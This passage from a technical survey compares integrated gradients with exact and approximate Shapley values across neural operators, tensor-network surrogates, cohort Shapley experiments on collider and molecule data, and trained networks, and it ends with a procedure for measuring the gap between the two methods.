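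| Data set | Players | Correlation, IG | Correlation, OperatorSHAP | Error, IG | Error, OperatorSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers' equation (1D fluid model) | 64 | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.043 | 0.100 |
| | 256 | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.094 | 0.195 |
| | 1,024 | 0.958 | 0.900 | 0.317 | 0.480 |
| Shallow water (2D) | 64 | 0.729 | 0.996 | 0.731 | 0.093 |
| | 256 | 0.915 | 0.964 | 0.455 | 0.311 |
| | 1,024 | 0.898 | 0.923 | 0.529 | 0.527 |
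| Flow past a cylinder (mesh) | 64 | 0.916 | 0.946 | 0.415 | 0.315 |

Stiller and colleagues report that IG performs about as well as OperatorSHAP on most of the data sets, which they attribute to the games being close to additive. On Burgers' equation, IG is closer to the Shapley values than OperatorSHAP is, even though OperatorSHAP is trained to approximate them. On shallow water with 64 players, IG is far from the Shapley values. An earlier version of the paper contained wrong IG results because a software bug affected gradients on Apple hardware.

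For the heat equation in one dimension, the correlation between IG and the reference Shapley values falls from 1.000 with 64 players to 0.945 with 1,024. The decline probably comes from sampling error in the reference, which estimates many more values from the same number of evaluations, rather than from a real difference between IG and the Shapley values on finer grids. The heat equation is linear, so the two are equal for its exact solution. At both resolutions, sums of the IG values also predict the worth of random coalitions almost perfectly, with an R² of 1.000.

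A second experiment replaces the prediction with a yes-or-no output that records whether the prediction is closer to its value for the full input than to its value for the baseline. This output jumps like a vote, so IG is zero for every region. OperatorSHAP, retrained on this game, still reaches correlations of 0.990, 0.975 and 0.831 on Burgers' equation with 64, 256 and 1,024 players. Stiller and colleagues do not prove that the Shapley values of this game converge as the grid becomes finer, so they compare against a new reference at each resolution. The correlations on Burgers' equation were higher when the model had kinks instead of jumps. With ReLUs in place of the smooth activation functions, which the proof doesn't cover, they were 0.995 and 0.990 for 64 and 256 players.

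Training OperatorSHAP takes so much computation that it saves work over the sampling methods only after about 11,000 to 370,000 explanations, depending on the data set. The explainer also does not always perform as well at resolutions it was not trained on. When training left out the finest grid, the correlation at that grid stayed at 0.900 for Burgers' equation but fell from 0.929 to 0.793 for the two-dimensional heat equation.

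For the two mesh data sets, Stiller and colleagues group the nodes into 64 boxes to reduce the number of players. The Shapley values in the table's last row are therefore for boxes, and a different grouping could change the total Shapley value for the same part of the flow but would not change its IG.

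## Surrogate models that are multilinear by construction

If a network is not multilinear, we can approximate it with a multilinear surrogate. The surrogate takes the n on/off variables z₁, …, zₙ as inputs, and we fit it to the network's outputs on masked inputs, which correspond to the corners of the cube. A multilinear surrogate that matches the network at every corner must be M, so applying Owen's formula to it gives the network's Shapley values. In practice, we fit the surrogate to a small sample of corners, so it only approximates M.

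### Two points for four features

Consider a surrogate with four features in which each feature matters only if all the earlier ones are present:

M̂(z) = 4z₁ + 2z₁z₂ + 6z₁z₂z₃ + 12z₁z₂z₃z₄.

The surrogate's partial derivatives have degree at most 3 along the diagonal, one less than the number of features, so two Gauss–Legendre points integrate them exactly, as in the spending example.

So few points are enough because a rule with m points has m positions and m weights, and these 2m numbers can be chosen so that the rule integrates 1, t, t² and every higher power up to t^(2m−1) exactly. For m = 2, the points are t ≈ 0.211 and t ≈ 0.789, with equal weights. Their average is 1/2, their squares average 1/3 and their cubes average 1/4, which are the integrals of t, t² and t³ from 0 to 1.

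| Feature | Derivative on the diagonal | t ≈ 0.211 | t ≈ 0.789 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 + 2t + 6t² + 12t³ | 4.804 | 15.196 | 10 |
| 2 | 2t + 6t² + 12t³ | 0.804 | 11.196 | 6 |
| 3 | 6t² + 12t³ | 0.381 | 9.619 | 5 |
| 4 | 12t³ | 0.113 | 5.887 | 3 |

The averages are the exact Shapley values of the surrogate, and they add up to 24, its output with all features present.

Another way is to evaluate each derivative at n points, solve a linear system for the polynomial's coefficients, and integrate the polynomial term by term. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that this system is ill-conditioned, so small rounding errors in the values can become large errors in the coefficients. Gauss–Legendre quadrature uses half as many points and doesn't require solving a linear system.

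### How a tensor network stores the function

The integral is fast to compute only if we can evaluate the surrogate without listing its 2ⁿ corner values, which a tensor network makes possible. The corner values form a tensor, a table with one index per feature, set to 0 if the feature is absent and 1 if it is present. A tensor network replaces this table with smaller ones, called cores, and recovers any entry by multiplying the cores and summing over the indices they share.

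The simplest kind is a tensor train, in which the cores form a chain. Each feature has two matrices, one for "absent" and one for "present". To get the value of a subset, we pick one matrix per feature and multiply them in order. At a point z inside the cube, we use the mixture (1 − zⱼ) · absent + zⱼ · present for feature j. Each zⱼ appears in only one matrix, so the product is multilinear.

In the example, the mixture for feature j has the rows (zⱼ, cⱼzⱼ) and (0, 1), where the constants cⱼ are 4, 2, 6 and 12. The top right entry of the product of the four matrices is

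z₁(4 + z₂(2 + z₃(6 + 12z₄))),

which is M̂.

The size of the matrices is the bond dimension, χ. A tensor train needs about 2χ²n numbers. With 50 features and χ = 16 this is fewer than 25,000, whereas the full table has about 10¹⁵ entries.

How large χ must be depends on the game. Suppose we cut the chain between features 2 and 3 and arrange the 16 corner values with one row for each subset of features 1 and 2 and one column for each subset of features 3 and 4.

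| | neither | 3 | 4 | 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 24 |

Only two rows are linearly independent, so the table has rank 2. Heidari and Rabusseau (2026) prove in *TN-SHAP-G* that the bond dimension at a cut, or the product of the bond dimensions if several bonds cross it, must be at least this rank. With χ = 1 at this cut, the best possible fit has a root-mean-square error of about 1.01 over the 16 corners, however many we use for fitting. For an arbitrary game with 20 features, the rank at the middle cut can reach 1,024, in which case the tensor train saves nothing.

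The derivative in zᵢ also takes little compute. We replace feature i's mixture with a constant matrix, its "present" matrix minus its "absent" matrix, and multiply as before. One pass from each end of the chain gives the partial products for all n derivatives.

Replacing two matrices gives a mixed second derivative. Its integral along the diagonal is the Shapley interaction index of the two features, which measures how much, on average, the presence of one changes the other's marginal contribution. For features 1 and 2, the mixed derivative is 2 + 6t + 12t², so the index is 2 + 3 + 4 = 9.

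If the model we want to explain is already a tensor network, we don't need a surrogate. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) gives an exact algorithm for this case and shows that the problem is easier for tensor trains than for tensor networks in general.

### TN-SHAP on data tables

*Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2026) introduces TN-SHAP, which fits one surrogate to a whole neighbourhood of similar inputs. The surrogate passes each feature value through its own small network and combines the results in a tensor network. Switching a feature off sets its transformed value to zero. The surrogate can therefore be nonlinear in the original features and still be multilinear in the on/off variables.

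They tested TN-SHAP on ReLU networks for three regression data sets with eight or ten features. On the Diabetes data, which has ten features, the surrogate needed about 250 network calls per neighbourhood, compared with 1,024 for evaluating every subset. The table compares TN-SHAP's values with exact ones for 89 test inputs. Cosine similarity is 1 if two sets of attributions are proportional. KernelSHAP-IQ estimates the same quantities by weighted regression on sampled subsets.

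| | Single features | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity, TN-SHAP | 0.994 | 0.637 | 0.143 |
| Cosine similarity, KernelSHAP-IQ, 100 calls | 0.990 | 0.498 | 0.085 |
| Cosine similarity, KernelSHAP-IQ, 1,000 calls | 0.980 | 0.633 | 0.175 |
| Time, TN-SHAP | 2.8 ms | 3.9 ms | 5.1 ms |
| Time, KernelSHAP-IQ, 100 calls | 87.5 ms | 87.5 ms | 178 ms |

TN-SHAP's times exclude fitting, which adds 65.4 ms per input when spread over the neighbourhood. For single features the total is 68.2 ms, so most of the speed advantage over 100 calls disappears.

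The accuracy comparison probably also disadvantages the sampling methods. Ten features have only 1,024 subsets, so with 10,000 calls these methods should be nearly exact for single features. But in the appendix, all four have the same cosine similarity of 0.992 and the same squared error. Their results match one another but not the reference, which suggests that they replaced absent features with different values than the reference did and so explained a slightly different game.

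The evidence is less direct for more features. On artificial functions that are exactly multilinear, TN-SHAP takes 3.5 ms for 10 features and 19.7 ms for 50, again excluding fitting time, while KernelSHAP-IQ takes 18.7 and 447.3 ms. On three kinds of function with 100 features, only ten of which matter, TN-SHAP found 76 to 98 percent of the relevant features from 1,000 calls.

The values of a multilinear function at n + 1 points on the diagonal determine only the sum of its coefficients for each subset size, not the whole function, as Heidari and colleagues write. The functions z₁ and z₂, for example, are equal everywhere on the diagonal. To separate the features, TN-SHAP has to switch each one on and off while the others stay at t.

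The printed algorithm for single features also uses the wrong weights. It computes the coefficients of the diagonal derivative and should then integrate by dividing the coefficient of t^s by s + 1, but it multiplies by s!(n − s − 1)!/n! instead. In an additive model with ten features, each feature would get only a tenth of its effect. The formula in the main text contains an extra factor that makes these weights correct.

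### TN-SHAP-G on molecules and proteins

A molecule is a graph with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges. TN-SHAP-G gives the surrogate the same structure, with one core per node and one bond between cores per edge. A core with d neighbours holds 2χ^d numbers, so the surrogate's size grows linearly with the number of nodes if no node has many neighbours.

The network's shape determines how many bonds cross each cut. Cutting a ring of atoms into two pieces breaks two bonds, while cutting a chain breaks only one. A tensor train for the same ring therefore typically needs a bond dimension of χ² where the ring-shaped network needs χ. In experiments with equal numbers of parameters, the graph-shaped surrogates recovered the Shapley values and interactions more accurately than tensor trains.

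Heidari and Rabusseau tested their method on graph neural networks, in which each node repeatedly combines information from its neighbours. The players are the nodes, and an absent node takes the average features of all nodes in the graph. The method samples subsets of nodes, queries the network on each, and fits the surrogate by minimising its squared error.

For molecules with up to 20 atoms from the Mutagenicity data set, the average cosine similarity with exact values was 0.993 for single atoms and 0.969 for pairs. TN-SHAP-G needed 50 network calls to exceed 0.95 for single atoms. Sampling random orders of the atoms took 500, and SHAP-IQ, another sampling method, took 5,000. The paper's introduction claims a similarity above 0.99 with 50 calls, but its comparison of methods at different numbers of calls supports only 0.95.

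TN-SHAP-G can still be slow for a single explanation. GraphSHAP-IQ computes exact values for graph neural networks by exploiting each node's dependence on only a limited neighbourhood. On 20 small molecules, GraphSHAP-IQ took 11.6 seconds and TN-SHAP-G took 197.8 seconds, mostly for fitting. TN-SHAP-G became faster overall after about 20 repeated queries on the same molecule, or about five in a faster setup on a graphics processor. Repeated queries are useful only if they compute something new, such as further interactions, because the Shapley values of the same molecule don't change.

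The advantage is clearer for large or dense graphs. The computation GraphSHAP-IQ needs grows exponentially with the size of the largest neighbourhood. It took 928 seconds for a molecule with 17 atoms in that neighbourhood, and it could handle fewer than 30 percent of the graphs in the PROTEINS data set, whose graphs have up to 620 nodes.

For the largest protein graphs, TN-SHAP-G groups the nodes into 12 to 18 regions and fits a surrogate to the regions. On ten graphs with 100 to 620 nodes, the surrogate explained more than 80 percent of the variance in the network's outputs on new masks. Computing exact values for comparison is impractical at this size. The attributions added up to the total change in output to within 10⁻⁵, but this checks only the integration, because a badly fitted surrogate would also pass.

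These experiments used 16 Gauss–Legendre points, which integrate polynomials of degree up to 31 exactly and are therefore exact for any multilinear function of up to 32 variables. If the surrogate is linear in the variables of each region, its degree along the diagonal can't exceed the number of regions, so 16 points are enough for the large graphs too. But two nodes in the same region then can't interact in the surrogate, even if they interact in the network.

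The low-rank assumption is less plausible for a graph transformer because every node can exchange information with every other. On six Mutagenicity molecules, a surrogate for such a model reached an R² of only 0.524, and the cosine similarity for single atoms was 0.915.

### Error passed on from the surrogate

The integration is exact, so any remaining error in the Shapley values comes from the fit at the corners. Shapley values are linear in the game, so this error is the Shapley value of the difference between the surrogate and the network. If the two differ by at most ε at every corner, each marginal contribution is wrong by at most 2ε, and so is the Shapley value, which is a weighted average of marginal contributions. The bound is sharp, because the surrogate could be too high by ε whenever feature i is present and too low by ε whenever it is absent. For interactions among k features,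 the bound is 2^k · ε, which may help explain why pairs and triples are harder to recover.

ε can be large even when the average fit is good, and errors at different corners affect the Shapley values by different amounts. With 20 features, an error of 1 at the corner where only feature i is present changes its Shapley value by 1/20. The same error at a corner with ten features present changes it by less than a millionth. About 88 percent of all masks contain between 7 and 13 features, so a uniform sample consists mostly of corners that each have little effect. Heidari and Rabusseau therefore draw many of their masks by first choosing the number of nodes, with every number equally likely.

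The number of queries needed for a given average error grows almost linearly with the number of nodes, if χ and the number of neighbours per node stay fixed. The theorem in the main text states that the error falls as 1/M for M queries, but the proof in the appendix only establishes 1/√M. More queries can't remove the error caused by a χ that is too small for the game.

### The surrogate and integrated gradients

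Because the surrogate is multilinear, applying IG to it gives its Shapley values. It does not give the IG of the original network. Suppose the interpolated network is

g(z) = 4z₁ + 2z₁z₂ + 6z₁z₂z₃ + 12z₁z₂z₃z₄³.

It has the same corner values as M̂, so a multilinear surrogate that fits all 16 corners exactly is M̂. However, the exponent of z₄ changes the integrated gradients.

| Feature | Shapley value, from the surrogate | IG of the network |
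|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 |

Feature 4 has the smallest Shapley value but the second largest IG. Two Gauss–Legendre points are also no longer enough for the network itself. They give feature 4 an IG of 5.5 instead of 6, because the network's derivative with respect to feature 4 is 36t⁵ on the diagonal, which takes three points to integrate exactly.

Fitting the surrogate to points inside the cube doesn't solve this. TN-SHAP uses such points, since it also queries the network with some features scaled by t. If the surrogate can't match both these outputs and the corners, fitting the extra points can make it less accurate at the corners, which determine the Shapley values. If a feature's own small network represents the curvature, for example by turning z₄ into z₄³, the surrogate can match g everywhere. But TN-SHAP then scales the transformed feature,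 so the result is still the Shapley value.

Even a close fit throughout the cube does not guarantee an accurate IG, because IG depends on slopes. For example, adding 0.01 · sin(1000(z₁ − z₂)) to g changes its value by at most 0.01 anywhere and not at all on the diagonal, but it raises feature 1's IG by 10 and lowers feature 2's by 10.

We can compute the IG integral exactly by restricting the network instead of fitting a surrogate. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds a graph neural network, PolyGIN, from linear operations and the activation function u + θu², where θ is learned. Each block at most doubles the degree, so with L blocks the score before the softmax is a polynomial of degree at most 2^L. Computing its IG exactly then takes 2^(L−1) Gauss–Legendre points (four for three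 blocks, for example), whatever the number of features.

The repeated squaring produces terms such as x₁²x₂, so with two or more blocks the exact IG generally differs from the Shapley values. With one block the score is quadratic, so a single gradient at the midpoint gives both the exact IG and the Shapley values.

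## Measured agreement on collider data, molecules and trained networks

Mase, Owen and Seiler introduced cohort Shapley in 2019 to explain a model's output using only observed cases, with no artificial inputs and no baseline. To explain one case, the target, we decide for each feature which values count as similar to the target's. Then v(S) is the average output of all cases that are similar to the target on every feature in S. For the empty set, this is the average over the whole data set. For the full set, it is usually the target's own output, because usually no other case is similar on every feature. The Shapley values divide the difference between these two numbers among the features.

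A case is either in the cohort or out of it, so this game has no gradient to integrate. Hama and colleagues therefore let cases leave gradually. As the dial zⱼ goes from 0 to 1, the weight of every case that is dissimilar in feature j falls by the factor 1 − zⱼ. Case i has the weight wᵢ(z) = ∏ (1 − zⱼ), with the product over the features in which it is dissimilar, and the target always has weight 1. The soft version of the game is the weighted average

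g(z) = Σ fᵢwᵢ(z) / Σ wᵢ(z),

where fᵢ is the output for case i. It equals v at every corner, and IG can integrate its gradient along the diagonal.

The numerator and denominator of g are multilinear, but their ratio usually is not. If each feature j joins S with probability zⱼ, the numerator is the expected sum of the cohort's outputs and the denominator is its expected size, so g is the ratio of two expected values, while M is the expected value of the ratio.

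Suppose there are two features and three cases. The target case has output 12 and the other two have output 0. One of those two differs from the target only in feature 1, and the second differs in both. The game's values are 4 for the empty set, 12 for feature 1, 6 for feature 2 and 12 for both, so the Shapley values are 7 and 1. The soft version of the game is 12/[1 + (1 − z₁) + (1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)], and IG gives 6.42 and 1.58.

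### Where the ratio is nearly multilinear

Let fₜ be the target's output and W(z) the total weight of all the other cases. We can rewrite the soft average as

g(z) = fₜ + Σ (fᵢ − fₜ)wᵢ(z) / (1 + W(z)).

The sum over the other cases is multilinear, so only the division by 1 + W causes a problem. If W is close to zero, dividing by 1 + W changes little.

With many features, W is close to zero at most points of the cube, because each weight is a product of many factors below 1. Suppose there are m other cases, each dissimilar to the target in at least k features. Hama and colleagues prove (Theorem 2) that at a uniformly random point of the cube, W is at least ε with probability at most (m²/ε) · exp(−k/4), which is small if k is large compared with the logarithm of m. Their proof also works with exp(−k/2) in place of exp(−k/4). With 2,000 other cases, this sharper bound guarantees that W is below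 0.1 at 99 percent of points once k reaches 45, while the published bound requires k to reach 89.

Theorem 3 shows that W is exactly zero at all but a fraction m/2^k of the corners, because only the target is left in the cohort there. Any other case stays only if S contains none of the features in which it is dissimilar to the target, which happens for at most one subset in 2^k.

These theorems are weaker evidence for agreement than they appear. Where W is close to zero, g is nearly multilinear mainly because it is close to fₜ and so nearly constant, but the attributions come from where g changes. Suppose 2,000 other cases each differ from the target in 100 features. On the diagonal W = 2,000(1 − t)^100, which falls to 1 at t = 0.073. By then g has moved halfway from the average to the target's output, and by t = 0.1 it has moved 95 percent of the way, so most of the attribution comes from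 the first tenth of the diagonal, where W is not small.

The corners in Theorem 3 have the same limitation. Once only the target is left, adding more features changes nothing, so the marginal contributions from these corners are all zero. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how close IG comes to cohort Shapley on real data.

### Electron collisions at CERN

Hama and colleagues first used data on collisions at CERN that produced pairs of electrons or positrons. A neural network predicts the pair's invariant mass, between 2 and 110 GeV, from 16 features such as the particles' energies, momenta and charges. Two values of a feature count as similar if they differ by at most 10 percent of its range. Sixteen features are few enough to compute cohort Shapley values exactly. Theorem 2 gives no guarantee here, because its bound is far above 1.

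The experiment compares the attributions indirectly, through scores called areas between curves (ABC). For the insertion score, we add features to S from largest attribution to smallest and plot v(S) after each step. The score is the area between this curve and the straight line joining its endpoints. A good ranking makes the curve rise early, which gives a large area. For the deletion score, we start with all features, remove them in the same order, and measure the area by which the resulting curve falls below the line joining its endpoints.

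The table shows average scores over 2,000 held-out collisions, for the network's predictions and for its residuals (the true masses minus the predictions).

| | Predictions, insertion | Predictions, deletion | Residuals, insertion | Residuals, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact cohort Shapley | 10.213 | 9.176 | 1.239 | 1.034 |
| IG of the soft version | 9.726 | 8.835 | 1.155 | 0.993 |
| Random order | −0.461 | 0.406 | −0.023 | 0.019 |

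IG reaches 93 to 96 percent of the exact method's score in all four columns. But ABC depends only on the order of the features, and very different attributions can produce the same order. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1) with a zero baseline, both methods rank feature 1 first, although the attributions they give each feature differ by 10. Both therefore have the same insertion curve, 0, 125, 216, and the same insertion score, 17.

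A higher score doesn't mean that a method is closer to the Shapley values. Hama and colleagues note that another ranking can score higher than the one from the true Shapley values. When they scored the CERN attributions by changing the network's inputs instead of refining a cohort, the soft version got 6.077 for insertion and exact cohort Shapley got 5.807. Averages over 2,000 collisions can also hide large differences in individual cases.

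The same experiment compared ordinary IG on the network itself with Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by regression on sampled subsets, using the same pairs of baseline and input. Kernel SHAP scored 18.535 for insertion and 16.752 for deletion. IG scored 18.289 and 16.315, which is 1.3 and 2.6 percent lower. For each input, Hama and colleagues took the 20 nearest collisions that differed from it in all 16 features, and used the one whose prediction differed most as the baseline. Nearby baselines probably favour agreement, since for smooth functions the relative gap between the two methods shrinks quickly as the input approaches the baseline.

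### Molecules with 1,024 features

The other data set describes molecules by 1,024 bits, each recording whether certain local structures are present. The quantity to explain is logP, which measures how much more readily a molecule dissolves in fats than in water. Computing exact cohort Shapley values would require evaluating 2^1,024 subsets of the bits, so Hama and colleagues compared IG with estimates from randomly sampled orderings of the bits.

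| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Seconds per molecule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, 2,049 samples | 0.052 | 0.063 | 0.5 |
| Sampling, 100,000 samples | 0.071 | 0.060 | 14.8 |
| Sampling, 500,000 samples | 0.149 | 0.179 | 74.5 |
| IG, 50 steps | 0.318 | 0.637 | 0.5 |
| IG, 200 steps | 0.330 | 0.664 | 0.7 |

IG gives a much better ranking for the same computing time. This does not show how close IG is to the exact values, because the sampled values are too noisy to stand in for them. The sampled values are right on average, but the noise changes the order of the 1,024 attributions, most of which are tiny, and the sampled values' scores are still rising at 500,000 samples.

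Theorem 2 might not cover these data either. A quarter of the bits are set in at most 26 of the 2,000 molecules, so similar molecules may differ in fewer than 45 bits.

For one randomly chosen molecule, the IG attributions add up to 1.620 instead of 1.658, a shortfall of 2.3 percent that Hama and colleagues put down to numerical integration. If g changes mostly near the start of the diagonal, most evenly spaced integration points are wasted on parts where g barely changes.

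### Exact values on trained networks

Few studies compare IG with exact Shapley values using the same trained network and baseline. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019) made an early comparison in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values*. They trained a fully connected network to predict the severity of Parkinson's disease from 18 features. They then computed exact Shapley values with a zero baseline for 100 patients' records, which required 262,144 network evaluations per record.

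For two larger networks, Ancona and colleagues ran a sampling method until it converged. One network classified DNA sequences of 200 letters, and the other classified 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. Sampling took about four hours for 50 digit images.

Ancona and colleagues wanted to test DASP, a new approximation that resembles Owen's for voting games. For each number of present features, DASP treats the weighted sums in the first layer as normally distributed and passes their means and variances through the later layers. It came closer to the Shapley values than IG did on all three networks. They show IG's errors and rank correlations only in plots, without exact figures for the gap.

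Feng and colleagues also show their differences only as histograms. Besides the additive function described earlier, they fitted ReLU networks to data from

x₁ + … + x₈ + x₁x₂ + 0.5x₃x₄² + 2max(x₅, x₆) + 1.5|x₇ + x₈|.

For x₁, the two methods agree exactly on the true function but not on the fitted network. For the other features, the differences are not much larger on the network than on the true function. Feng and colleagues conclude that the differences are "not excessively big".

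We can check this for the true function, with each feature uniform between −1 and 2 and a baseline of 0.5. The gap is small for x₃, which is in the polynomial term, but not for x₅, which is in the maximum. For x₃, it is |d₃|d₄²/12, which averages 0.047. For x₅, it is the smaller of |d₅| and |d₆| if both features move in the same direction, and zero otherwise. This averages 0.25 and can reach 1.5, while a single linear term such as x₇ changes the output by 0.75 on average.

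More recent figures are harder to interpret. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) uses a small ReLU network to predict the sentiment of film reviews from 116 features. A sparse autoencoder, which splits a language model's internal activations into many separate features, extracted the features from GPT-2 Small. The rank correlations between IG, SHAP and the gradient multiplied by the input range from 0.42 to 0.80.

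The SHAP values for the ReLU network come from DeepExplainer, which approximates Shapley values layer by layer using 100 background examples. These correlations therefore don't measure the gap between IG and exact Shapley values for a shared baseline. Xie and Al-Moubayed also changed the features inside GPT-2 and found that the sizes of the effects had a rank correlation of only about 0.28 with either SHAP or IG, which was weaker than the agreement between the two methods.

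In Stiller and colleagues' tests on neural operators, the correlation between IG and sampled Shapley values ranged from 0.729 to 0.999. This range suggests that the gap between the two methods depends strongly on the network and the data.

### Three causes of a measured gap

A comparison can show a gap between SHAP and IG solely because their baselines differ, even for a function on which the two methods agree exactly. Suppose F = x², the input is 3 and the background data are 0 and 2. SHAP subtracts the average output over the background, (0 + 4)/2 = 2, and attributes 9 − 2 = 7 to the feature. With the average background value, 1, as its baseline, IG attributes 9 − 1² = 8.

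Sundararajan and Najmi define the Shapley value with background data as the average of the baseline Shapley values over random baselines, so for a fair comparison we must average IG over the same baselines. Sarpong and Commey cite a study of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Such figures reflect differences in baselines as well as differences between the methods.

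Numerical integration errors can be as large as the difference between IG and the Shapley value. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) calculate IG exactly for ReLU networks. They follow the line from baseline to input through the network and find every point where a unit switches. The gradient is constant between these points, so IG is a finite sum. They also computed IG with the usual approximation, using enough steps for the attributions to add up approximately to the change in output. Compared with the exact values, the average relative error was 24, 25 and 45 percent on three image networks.

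Attributions can add up to the correct total even when they are individually wrong, because errors in different features can cancel. For example, the function min(x₁, ½) + max(0, x₂ − ½) is additively separable, so both methods give ½ to each feature between (0, 0) and (1, 1). A five-step approximation of integrated gradients that evaluates the gradient at the start of each step gives 0.6 and 0.4, which still add up to 1.

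To keep the error within 5 percent, Sotoudeh and Thakur needed an average of 137 to 269 steps, depending on the network. The trapezoidal rule, which gives the two endpoints half weight, needed 92 to 223. These averages exclude images that needed more than 1,000 steps.

A gap between integrated gradients and the Shapley value means that the network does not meet the conditions for agreement at this input and baseline, provided that both methods use the same baseline, the integral is accurate and the Shapley values are exact.

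### A test for up to about 16 features

With 16 features, the cube has 65,536 corners, which a small network can evaluate quickly. The following procedure then measures the gap directly.

1. Fix the output, the features, the input x and the baseline x', and use them for both methods. A logit and a probability can give different answers.
2. Evaluate the network at all 2ⁿ corners. For each feature i and each s from 0 to n − 1, average the marginal contributions of i over all subsets with s other features.
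3. Average these n numbers to get the Shapley value, which by Owen's formula is the integral of ∂M/∂zᵢ along the diagonal.
4. Integrate the gradient of g along the diagonal. Double the number of steps until every feature's attribution stops changing, not only their sum. For a ReLU network, the exact method of Sotoudeh and Thakur removes this error altogether.
5. Subtract the Shapley value from IG for each feature, and compare the differences with the remaining numerical error. They should add up to zero.

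We can try this on the neuron max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1), with baseline (0, 0, 0) and input (1, 1, 1). The last column uses only ten steps and takes the gradient at the start of each.

| Feature | Average contribution with 0, 1 and 2 others present | Shapley | IG, exact | IG, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 2 | 1.667 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.667 | 0.75 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.667 | 0.75 | 0.7 |

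With ten steps, feature 1's IG attribution appears to be 0.267 below its Shapley value. Integration error accounts for 0.1 of this gap, and the other 0.167 is a real difference between the methods. The integration error is detectable here because the last column adds up to 2.8 instead of 3.

The sums can be equal even when the baselines differ. If we move the baseline to (¼, ¼, ¼), the output there is still 0 and the total is still 3. But the neuron no longer switches off anywhere in the box, so the Shapley values become 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75.

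Plotting ∂g/∂zᵢ and ∂M/∂zᵢ along the diagonal also helps. For feature 1 of the neuron, the slope of g is 0 up to t = ¼ and 2 after that, while the slope of M rises smoothly from 1 to 2. Two such curves can differ widely and still have the same average, so the test is worth repeating for several inputs whose features change by unequal amounts.

Each additional feature doubles the number of corners. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, avoid visiting all of them by computing guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the Shapley values. They divide the subsets into groups by fixing some features as present and others as absent, and bound the marginal contributions in each group with methods from neural network verification. A group with r features fixed as present and q as absent has the total Shapley weight

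r!q!/(r + q + 1)! = ∫₀¹ t^r (1 − t)^q dt,

the same integral as in the proof of Owen's formula. Splitting the groups further tightens the bounds until they meet at the exact value. For a linear network the first bounds are already exact, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially with the number of features. Boetius and colleagues average over background data, and with a single background point their game is the feature-subset game. If a feature's IG lies outside its bounds by more than the integration error, the two methods disagree on that feature, even if the exact Shapley value is still unknown.
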